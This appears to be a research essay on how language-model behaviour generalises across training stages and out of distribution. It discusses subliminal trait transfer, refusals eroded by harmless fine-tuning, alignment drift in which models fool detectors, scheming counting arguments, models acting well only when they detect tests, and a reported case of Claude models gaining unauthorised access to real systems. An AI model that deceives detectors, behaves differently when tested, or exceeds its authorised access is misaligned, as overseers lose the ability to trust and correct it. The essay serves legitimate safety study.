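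The rise in reward-seeking that OpenAI and Apollo Research measured in o3 is consistent with the prediction, while vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3. Neither result tests the prediction properly. A proper test would need several runs with the same starting model and the same amount of computation, but different numbers of tasks.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A trait can also spread from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the purely numerical outputs and fine-tuned another model, the student, on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. They named the effect subliminal learning.

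Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on these sequences gave harmful answers to unrelated questions roughly 10% of the time. Traits generally passed only between models that came from the same starting weights. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, because a student from a different family should have picked up such a message too.

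Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the role of the starting weights. Let θ be the shared starting weights. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on some loss L, such as one that is low when the model prefers owls, and reaches θ + εv, where v points downhill on L. The student starts at θ and takes one small step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs on arbitrary inputs. Let J be the table of rates at which the outputs on those inputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs have changed by about εJv, and for squared error with step size η, the student's weights change by

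Δθ = ηεJᵀJv

The dot product of this change with v is ηε|Jv|², which is never negative, so the student's step cannot point uphill on L, whatever the inputs. If the teacher's training changed its outputs on those inputs at all, a small enough step by the student also lowers L. Copying the teacher on numbers then moves the student at least slightly towards loving owls.

The two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates this. A student starts with weights of 0.5 and −0.1, and its teacher is the same model with w₁ raised to 0.6. The student is trained to match the teacher on the input (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 0.5 and the student 0.4. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. Its answer to (1, 0) rises from 0.5 to 0.55, half of the teacher's change, although it never trained on that input. A student that starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 outputs 0.6 for (1, 1), so training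 lowers each weight by 0.05 to bring the output down to 0.5. Its answer to (1, 0) falls from 0.1 to 0.05, further from the teacher's answer of 0.6.

The theorem covers a single small training step and gives the direction of the change but not its size. Real students take many steps, and the direction can change as they go. Still, Cloud and colleagues found the same dependence on starting weights in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They trained a student on images of random noise to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, which did not stand for any digit. The student learned to recognise more than half of real digits, provided that it shared the teacher's starting weights.

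Such a trait can weaken yet persist when each student becomes the next teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed three lineages of models for ten generations. The trait appeared in 56% of answers after the first generation and 21% after the tenth, whereas none of the original model's 300 answers showed it. The trait's internal trace faded less than the behaviour, so a test based only on answers would have understated how much of the trait remained. In one of the later layers, a probe that measures the trait from the model's activations still gave 58% of the first teacher's value in the tenth generation.

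Subliminal learning matters in practice because companies often train one model on another's outputs. Reflection, for example, merged separate expert versions of its language model by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). If such models come from the same pre-trained weights, removing every mention of an unwanted trait from the data may not stop the trait from spreading.

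### Which untargeted traits are neutral

The theorem's reasoning also gives an exact condition for neutrality. Let g be the list of rates at which a trait changes with each weight. A small training step Δθ changes the trait by about g·Δθ, which is each rate times the change in its weight, summed over all weights. The trait is neutral under training only if this sum stays at zero for the whole run. If the sum is zero on average but varies at random, the trait drifts.

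In the two-weight model, plain gradient descent leaves the difference d between the weights unchanged. It does change the answer to (1, 0), which is the behaviour an engineer would care about, because that answer depends on both d and a quantity that training changes.

Most behaviours of a large model are probably mixtures of this kind. Behaviours share internal features, which is why the hammer spread to untried rules and a liking for owls could pass from one model to another through numbers. If behaviours corresponded to random directions in the space of weights, we would expect nearly every unrewarded trait to be neutral, because two random directions in a network with a billion weights are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.00003.

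Of the traits that can affect behaviour, those most likely to be neutral are preferences between things that never differ in training, like d, and features such as the five controls that Soubki and colleagues tracked. Even these are neutral only for a particular model, set of tasks and training method. Weight decay changes d, and a feature that is uncorrelated with reward on school mathematics may be correlated with it on legal questions. A trait's absence from the reward function is therefore weak evidence that training will not change it.

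## Whether behaviour lasts once training stops testing it

Developers train a language model in stages, and a later stage often doesn't test behaviour that an earlier one taught. For example, a company may teach its model to refuse dangerous requests, and a customer may then fine-tune it on accounting questions, none of which calls for a refusal. Biologists use the term relaxed selection for the similar case in which a trait no longer affects survival or reproduction. In Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, bacteria lost some unused abilities early, as a side effect of adapting to glucose, and others much later, as random mutations accumulated. A model could likewise lose earlier behaviour as a side effect of learning a new task or through the gradual build-up of random changes.

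### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Before and after one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data lowered its share only to 21.8%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

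Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on just 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, up to 85.7% of the answers to such requests were unsafe. A model trained on science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after similar fine-tuning.

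Other researchers had attributed the loss of refusals to a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues compared examples with strong conflict, weak conflict and a random selection, and all three did comparable damage. They also decoded the model's internal state at each layer to see whether it favoured words that begin a refusal or a compliant answer. The refusal signal still grew through the layers of the fine-tuned model, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could also halve the rate of unsafe answers without retraining.

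Refusals vanished within 100 examples, whichever examples the experimenters chose, which looks more like the bacteria's early losses than their slow decay. Every example showed an assistant doing as the user asked, so although the data never tested refusals, they strengthened compliance, which competes with refusing.

Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more harm to safety. According to *DataRx* (2026), some earlier studies may have underestimated the danger because they used small steps and models with strong safety training. In its experiments, Mistral, which started with the weakest protection, became much less safe even with small steps.

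Later training can also work against an earlier behaviour, which is different from relaxed selection. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise documents containing false or offensive claims. A faithful summary reports such a claim as the document makes it. On safety-related documents, the open model Tulu-3 70B wrote faithful summaries 90.9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, but only 36.3% of the time after the next stage, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After that stage, it reported the opposite of the document's claim, without any warning, in 46.9% of cases. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the pairs included faithful summaries of such claims as rejected answers.

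### What holds untested behaviour in place

Engineers often use a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler) to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. As Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) write it in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, training then maximises

average reward − β · D(π‖π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence D is

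D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

summed over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart.

With a penalty for departing from the old model, the best solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the old model, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original probability ratio, however small β is. For example, if polite and rude correct answers earn the same reward and the old model wrote polite ones three times as often, the ideal new model does too.

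The penalty has two weaknesses. First, its pull towards the old ratio is proportional to β, and Cho and colleagues used values of 0.001 and 0.0001, so training may end long before the penalty has much effect. Weight decay was slow in the two-weight model for the same reason. Second, engineers normally compute the penalty on the training prompts, so in a run on mathematics problems it does not directly constrain answers to requests for a bomb recipe.

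Cho and colleagues nevertheless found that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code did little harm to safety. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after supervised fine-tuning. The average makes reinforcement learning look safer than it is, because it includes two versions of a mathematics model that started out very unsafe and improved. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, the harmful share for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning. Two supervised versions of the same model reached 27.5% and 50.3%, but they were trained on different data.

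Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made a fairer comparison of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, giving both the same prompts and leaving out the KL penalty. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested its old abilities on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on those benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could match it on the new skill only by losing much more of the old abilities.

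The main reason appears to be the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just produced, so each update shifts probability among answers it was already likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers from elsewhere. To check this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues tested one method that used only the model's own correct answers and another that used both good and bad answers from outside. The first caused as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

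They also built a miniature version in which a network may label an even digit with any even digit and an odd digit with any odd one, so many different networks get a perfect score. Suppose a network starts by labelling a picture of a 4 as "4" with probability 60%, "8" with 15% and "9" with 25%. Removing the wrong label and rescaling the others gives 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.29 from the starting probabilities. This is the closest perfect solution to the start, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends there. Supervised training that always supplies the label "8" also gets a perfect score, but with a divergence of 1.90.

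Gradient descent in a linear model also ends at the nearest perfect fit, but there distance is measured between weights, and here between behaviours. In the digit experiment, the divergence between the old and new networks on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how badly the network forgot an old task, recognising clothes, while the distance the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. When the researchers worked out the nearest perfect labels and used them for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

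For language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a shift on one task would harm performance on another, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

### Reasoning text that nobody grades

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so the wording of the reasoning goes untested. People care about the wording because they read the reasoning to check what a model is doing.

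DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct answers, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising the mixture made the text more readable but lowered performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a stranger passage from GPT-5's reasoning, which includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Text meant for users has also become odd. Somebody has built a translator for the idiom of Anthropic's Claude models. It turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge."

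Sullivan and Koller attribute such language to drift, which they define as the divergence between human language and a model's output. They prove that a model can keep improving its reward while drift grows without limit. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts limits the drift. They also prove that the maximum reward rises with the drift allowed, and conclude that developers cannot restrain drift without giving up some performance.

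That last theorem is weaker than it sounds. The best possible model always gives the same answer to a question, while people occasionally give others, and under the definition this difference alone makes the drift infinite, even if the reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but they argue that if a model wrote a typical mistaken human argument and followed it with the right answer, the words of the argument must have changed their meaning. That does not show that the reasoning has to become hard to read.

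Their experiment used three small models and school mathematics problems, with five runs per model for each training method. To measure legibility, they cut the models' solutions short and had other models predict the answer without seeing the question. Solutions from Llama and Gemma were less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. These solutions were also less legible to other runs of the same model trained in the same way, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.

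Qwen showed no such loss. It could already solve many of the problems, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn almost from scratch, so Sullivan and Koller propose that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. With only three models, other differences between Qwen and the other two could also explain the result. The supervised runs also used clearly written solutions as training data, so part of the gap may come from supervised training improving legibility rather than reinforcement learning reducing it.

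Another possible cause is pressure to be brief. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, separated this from drift by training a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most sentences could be written in a longer or shorter form, such as with or without an optional "that", and both counted as correct. Without a length or KL penalty, the final share of short forms ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds. Adding any length penalty led every run to use the short form almost always. Adding a KL penalty as well made the share of short forms rise more gradually as the length penalty increased.

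These runs show a trait drifting when untested, the same trait under selection, and a KL penalty slowing its change. The preference for brevity also carried over to similar constructions that were not in the training data. It carried over to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the KL penalty.

Clark and colleagues suspect that similar pressure explains why recent models write so densely. In Olmo 3, rare word combinations were more common in the chat model than in the base model, and more common still in the reasoning model. The evidence about commercial models is circumstantial, because outsiders cannot observe their training. The trend can also reverse, as it did when Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer hard-to-read constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

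The strange text may also be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 experiment by Arun Jose in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably lowered their performance. If the passages help, there was selection for them, in Sober's terms. But removing them also makes the model continue from text unlike anything it would have written, which alone could cause mistakes.

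We can distinguish the effect of a length penalty from drift by repeating the training runs, as we can for hitchhiking. Usefulness is harder to recognise this way, because several private codes might serve a model equally well and different runs could produce different ones.

### The alignment drift hypothesis

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal ask whether a model's goals could drift the way its wording does. Their alignment drift hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests. The modifications could be further training or changes to an agent's long-term memory.

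Their first toy model is a population of 10,000 aligned agents. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and its misalignment is either detectable or not. The tests remove agents with detectable misalignment and leave those with undetectable misalignment in place. New aligned agents, with characteristics drawn from the current population, replace the ones removed.

Misalignment therefore accumulates more and more slowly, because the agents most prone to drift do so first. After t steps, the agents that are still aligned typically take about t more steps to drift, so the share that drifts at the next step is roughly proportional to 1/t. The sum of these shares grows logarithmically with t, so alignment falls about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The total loss depends on the starting population and is much larger if very stable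 agents are rare.

The second toy model is a single system trained by gradient descent, and it behaves much like the model with two weights. A detector reports a + b, up to a maximum of 1, where a is the system's true alignment and b is the detector's bias. Training rewards a high report, and occasionally a small random nudge lowers a. Suppose the system starts with a = 1 and b = 0, and each nudge lowers a by 0.1. After the first nudge, training raises a and b by 0.05 each, because the report has the same slope in both. The report returns to 1, but a is now only 0.95. After enough nudges, a falls to 0 while the detector still reports 1.

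Clymer and colleagues found that random errors in the detector also increase its bias. Alignment no longer fell to zero when they added a penalty for bias. In a real model, such a penalty might arise if fooling a detector damaged internal representations the model needs for its work.

A model that hides its misalignment well is also a very specific thing, so random changes might be expected to break the deception as easily as the alignment. The hypothesis needs an asymmetry, which Clymer and colleagues state as three claims about the space of possible weights:

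- Models that are covertly misaligned but score as well as aligned ones occupy a far larger total region than aligned models do.
- Paths of low loss connect the two kinds of region.
- After long training, a model is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

The low-loss paths between image classifiers make the second claim plausible, although those classifiers differed in their mistakes rather than their goals. The third claim requires something that keeps the weights changing, such as noise, because plain gradient descent can stop at a nearby solution. On-policy training also tends to lead to a nearby solution.

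Clymer and colleagues cite two findings as evidence for the hypothesis. Refusals disappeared in the work of Qi and colleagues, and Chris Cundy and colleagues found that lie detectors become less effective when developers train against them. As evidence against it, they note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning appears mostly benign, even though nobody trained it to be honest or harmless. Most of the misalignment they have seen also looks like a character from the pre-training data or a habit that reinforcement learning rewarded, rather than a goal that a model acquired by chance. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but might fit more powerful systems better.

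One experiment on this question was inconclusive. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on neutral instructions and gave it dilemmas in which it could break the law to protect itself, and its choices hardly changed. In GPT-4o-mini, misaligned choices became more common and then less common again.

The lost refusals are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they first appear. A reader of the post argued that a model whose fine-tuning is broken should mostly revert towards its base model, which may behave badly but is unlikely to have coherent goals of its own. A model that helps anyone with anything is dangerous, but it has no reason to conceal this, so a simple test with harmful requests exposes the problem.

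### Counting aligned and misaligned solutions

The claim about larger regions is a form of the counting argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed in a 2023 report on scheming. Almost any long-term goal can lead a model to scheme, whereas an aligned model's goals have to match what its developers want. Far more schemers than aligned models could therefore earn a high score, which seems to make a schemer the more likely result. Carlsmith relied on a looser version, which treats the variety of possible schemers as a reason to take that outcome seriously without assuming that every possible model is equally likely.

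In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning, which counts possibilities, would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise, because most functions that fit a set of training data fail on new inputs. A count is meaningless without a measure that assigns a weight to each possibility, and nothing justifies weighting every function or goal equally.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that this refutes only the wrong way of counting. Counting settings of the weights instead, which favours simple functions, correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it leaves open whether more settings produce schemers or aligned models.

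Schemers can outnumber aligned solutions and still fill less of the weight space. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 1,000 kinds of schemer fit the data for every aligned solution, and that each extra bit needed to describe a solution halves its share of the weight space. If each schemer takes 5 more bits to describe than the aligned solution, schemers together fill about 31 times as much space as the aligned solution. With 20 extra bits, they fill about a thousandth as much. Nobody knows the true numbers, or even whether a schemer takes more bits to describe than an aligned model.

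A more direct experiment would train some copies of a model to be aligned and others to pursue a hidden goal, with matching training scores. Researchers would then continue the same neutral training on all of them, with many seeds, and count how often aligned copies become misaligned and the reverse. In a purely random walk that has settled down, the ratio of these two crossing rates equals the ratio of the volumes of the misaligned and aligned regions. If aligned copies became misaligned ten times as often as the reverse, the misaligned region would be about ten times larger. Real training is not a random walk, but developers need to know its crossing rates anyway. If hardly any copies crossed, the volumes would make little difference over that length of training.

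Clymer and colleagues started only from aligned models. The harder part of the experiment would be telling when a copy had switched between aligned and misaligned. Researchers know what to look for in a copy whose hidden goal they planted, but an aligned copy that drifted could acquire a goal nobody had thought to test for.

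## What can be guaranteed outside the training distribution

Suppose engineers run 10,000 independent tests on a finished model, and it passes them all. If the model fails on a share p of such inputs, its chance of passing every test is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%. The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate on inputs of this kind is under about 0.03%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A model that handles a million requests a day could still fail on 300 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

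To extend the bound to other inputs, let t(x) be the frequency of input x in testing, q(x) its frequency in use, and F(x) the model's chance of failing on it. Then

failure rate in use = Σ q(x)F(x) = Σ (q(x)/t(x)) · t(x)F(x)

If no input is more than 100 times more common in use than in testing, the failure rate in use is below 100 × 0.03%, or 3%. Above a ratio of about 3,300, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Testing gives no bound on the failure rate for inputs it never produces, because a model could fail on all of them and still pass every test. If such inputs make up 2% of use and the ratio is at most 100 for the rest, the bound on the overall failure rate is 2% + 3%, or 5%.

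The engineers must also finish changing the model before they test it. If they retrain it after a failure and rerun the same tests, it may pass because it has learned those particular tests. They must also notice every failure, because the bound doubles if graders catch only half of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard catching every failure can be. The company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A fourth case later turned up in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

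### Testing many requirements

A low average failure rate can hide a serious weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, compare two self-driving programs. One imitates human drivers slightly better on wide roads but much worse in rare hazards, yet it can get the better average score. They therefore replace the single score with many requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of situations and limit on the acceptable loss. Good driving on wide roads then cannot make up for collisions, and testers can examine hazards far more often than drivers meet them.

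Their validation theorem treats the requirements themselves as a random sample. A model's violation of a requirement is the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the limit, with losses and limits between 0 and 1. The aim is to estimate how much larger the average violation is over all requirements than over those used in training. To get within ε of the true gap with probability 1 − δ, the simplest method needs

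N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

fresh requirements, with 1/ε examples of each, and as many examples again from the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples. Even then, an error of 0.1 could conceal the worst possible failure on one requirement in ten. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples when ε is small.

The theorem makes no assumption about the network or how it was trained, which is the best argument for relying on coverage. But it assumes that testers can draw requirements at random from everything the developers care about. Nobody has a complete list to draw from, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the choice of requirements as an open problem. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, consider some gap between training and deployment inevitable,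 because developers train on curated sets of tasks.

Developers can bring more of the situations that matter into the training distribution, as *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes. A reader objected that Anthropic had apparently done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the model became more aware of being tested. Training on these situations also leaves fewer of them for an independent test.

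### Error under a changed distribution

Engineers sometimes know which inputs a model will meet but not the right answers to them. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for this case:

error in use ≤ error in training + ½d + λ

An ordinary held-out test estimates the first term. The second term, ½d, is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules the learning procedure could return, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in use. It is large when two rules agree on nearly all training inputs but disagree on many of the new ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, in training plus use, that any single available rule achieves. A large λ means that no available rule does well in both settings.

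Suppose a program can learn only two rules, to snap at flies or to snap at dark moving dots, and the two always agree in training. If 20% of the inputs in deployment are dark pellets, the rules disagree on those inputs and ½d is 0.2. The fly rule is right in both settings, so λ is zero, and a program with no training errors has an error of at most 20% in deployment. This bound is the same for both rules, although the dot rule is wrong on 20% of the inputs and the fly rule on none.

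A large neural network can compute almost any rule. If training and use have no inputs in common, two of these rules agree on every training input and disagree on every new one. ½d is then 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Engineers can estimate d without right answers, but estimating λ requires right answers for inputs from actual use. Ben-David, Tyler Lu and colleagues also proved in 2010 that a guarantee requires both terms to be small, even if each input has the same right answer in training and in use.

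*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adapts the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" to safety. Grue is a made-up colour that is green up to some date and blue afterwards. Similarly, an answer is "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise, where E is any condition that holds throughout training but not in deployment. Every safe answer in training is also saferous, so the same data could teach a model to give safe answers or saferous ones.

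*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives a similar result for programs that learn to judge answers as good or bad. In its example, any yes-or-no judge learned from the training data alone is wrong at least half the time, on average over the possible true standards. The result might not apply to a judge that ranks answers.

These results do not account for training's bias towards simple rules. A saferous model needs the condition E as well as a rule for what is safe. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, a condition that takes 20 bits makes the saferous rule about a million times less likely than the safe one. This is the strongest argument for relying on inductive bias, but it depends on which concepts the model already represents. A model that already represents whether it is being tested needs hardly any extra bits to use that as E.

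The evidence that good behaviour carries over is encouraging but indirect. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits improved behaviour in fields outside the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a baseline model with two others, one trained on articles intended to encourage aligned behaviour and one on articles intended to discourage it. On multiple-choice questions about chances to misbehave, the three ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in earlier work by others. Choosing the right answer to such a question is also much easier than passing up a real chance to misbehave.

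### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

In reward learning, a program observes an expert's choices or people's preferences and infers a reward function that would explain them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what such a program cannot discover even with unlimited data. The results also matter to anyone who tries to infer a model's goals from its behaviour in tests.

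An agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). Each reward counts γ times as much as it would have one step earlier, where γ is a number below 1. Now choose any number Φ for each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for one room and zero elsewhere, the agent gains 9 on entering the room and loses 10 on leaving it. If it leaves at the next step, the loss is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. In general, the total discounted reward for any course of action changes by −Φ of the starting state. This amount doesn't depend on what the agent does, so its best choices stay the same, and the change can't be detected from a record of them. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best choices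 unchanged.

Potential shaping leaves the best choices unchanged in any environment with the same γ. Other undetectable changes to the reward do so only under certain conditions. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal odds. A reward of 5 for each outcome has the same average as 10 for the first and 0 for the second, so both reward functions lead to the same choices. If the odds of the first outcome rise to 90% in deployment, the averages become 5 and 9. An agent that could get a certain reward of 7 instead would then take the action only under the second reward function.

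Behaviour also gives no information about rewards for events that cannot happen in the training environment. If an agent never has access to its own log file during training, its behaviour is consistent with any reward for editing that file, however large.

Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether such ambiguity matters. The data are sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. We therefore do not need to know the reward exactly, but the purpose has to include the conditions in which people will use the system. Observing choices in several environments helps reduce the ambiguity. In the gambling example, a second environment with 90% odds would distinguish the two reward functions.

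### Choosing which situations to train

Developers cannot train a model on every situation. Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model the choice of which situations to include, and find that the value of generalisation vanishes when any bias is possible. Suppose a developer trains a model on situation A and considers using it in situation B, where its behaviour will be off by an unknown bias b, giving a loss of b². Leaving B to a human gives a loss of 1. If b has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the model's expected loss is 0.25, so generalisation from A to B reduces the expected loss by 0.75. If the standard deviation is 2, the model's expected loss is 4, so the developer leaves B to the human and generalisation has no benefit. If b could be anything at all, good behaviour in A is no evidence about behaviour in B, and the developer has to train or test on B itself.

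*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) calculates the best mixture of training situations for a limited number of examples. With few examples, training should overrepresent common situations relative to their frequency in use and leave out some rare ones entirely. With a very large number of examples, every situation should get an equal share.

This pattern appears if, for instance, nothing learned in one situation carries over to another and the error in each shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose one situation makes up 90% of use and another 10%, and every 100 examples of either divide its error by e, or about 2.7. If the budget is 220 examples or fewer, all of them should go to the common situation. A budget of 1,000 should be split 610 to 390, and a budget of 10,000 almost evenly. These splits minimise the number of errors but ignore how bad they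 are. If an error in the rare situation does 100 times as much harm, the first 241 examples should go to the rare situation instead.

A middle course is to assume that generalisation works within groups of situations. The main theorem of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of any other. In an extension, the outcomes fall into known groups, and the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. A million outcomes in 1,000 groups would then need only 1,000 checks. Finding the groups is difficult. Distances between a model's internal activations might help, since they predicted fairly well where bad behaviour would spread after narrow fine-tuning. But two prompts with similar activations can still differ in whether a serious crime would succeed.

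### What broad competence requires

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent whose decisions stay close to optimal across a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, meaning a model of which things affect which others and how strongly.

The proof recovers this model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a gardener should water the plants unless the chance of rain exceeds 40%. An experimenter mixes the normal weather with a world in which it always rains, tells the gardener the proportions, and finds the mixture at which the gardener stops watering. If this happens when the rainy world makes up one third of the mixture, the normal chance of rain r must satisfy 1/3 + (2/3)r = 0.4, so r is 10%. A gardener who decides correctly for every such mixture must in effect know r.

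The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must be told what has changed, its decisions must not influence the conditions that determine its success, and the best decision must differ between environments. The agent must also do well over the whole range of changes. If it performs badly under some of them, it need not have an accurate model of the parts of the world those changes involve.

In 2025 Richens, David Abel and colleagues extended the result to agents that pursue goals over many steps. The result requires an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other. The agent must also achieve a large family of goals nearly as often as possible. To find out what the agent has learned about an event, an experimenter offers it a choice between two goals, such as making the event happen at most k times in 100 attempts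 or more than k times. If the agent has learned that the event has a 70% chance, it will switch goals when k is near 70. Longer goals give more accurate estimates. An agent that optimises only for the next step need not have learned a model of its environment.

These theorems do not contradict Gao and Wolitzky, because they assume that the agent succeeds under many changes, which an agent with arbitrary biases would not do. The theorems are mainly about what the agent knows. In both papers the goals come from outside, and an accurate model of the world is useful for almost any goal, including harmful ones. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun still played skilfully. Training on varied environments therefore gives developers more reason to expect that an agent will be competent in new conditions than that it will pursue the intended goal.

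### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Stress tests, such as those of D'Amour and colleagues, can extend coverage to unusual inputs, but some inputs are too dangerous to test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue, for instance by escaping human control, "dangerous inputs". Developers cannot give a powerful AI a real chance to seize control to see whether it does, so t(x) in the earlier formula is zero by design for the inputs that matter most.

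Carlsmith's plan has four steps. The first is to make the AI follow instructions on safe inputs, and the second is to make sure it is not faking its good behaviour. The third is to study how it generalises until there is good reason to expect the same behaviour on dangerous inputs. This relies on studying similar transitions that are safe to test, such as from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones. The fourth is to give the AI instructions that rule out going rogue. He considers the first three steps hard and the last comparatively easy.

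In favour of this approach, Carlsmith notes that he is confident his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. An AI also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, and researchers can run far more controlled experiments on an AI than on any person. But as an AI becomes more capable, more inputs become dangerous and fewer can be tested safely.

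In a small-scale test of the step from low stakes to high ones, researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B to avoid risk in low-stakes gambles, then gave it choices with astronomically high stakes. It chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and between 39% and 70% afterwards, depending on the method. Some caution clearly carried over, but even with the best method the model took the risky option about 30% of the time, which is far from safe. The experiment also did not involve a model trying to hide its preferences.

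### Models that recognise tests

Testing is even less informative about a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because only the tests it fails to recognise are useful. If it recognises 99% of 10,000 tests, 100 useful ones remain, and passing all of them gives an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate. If it recognises 99.9%, only ten remain and the bound rises to 26%. Both bounds hold only if the unrecognised tests resemble real use.

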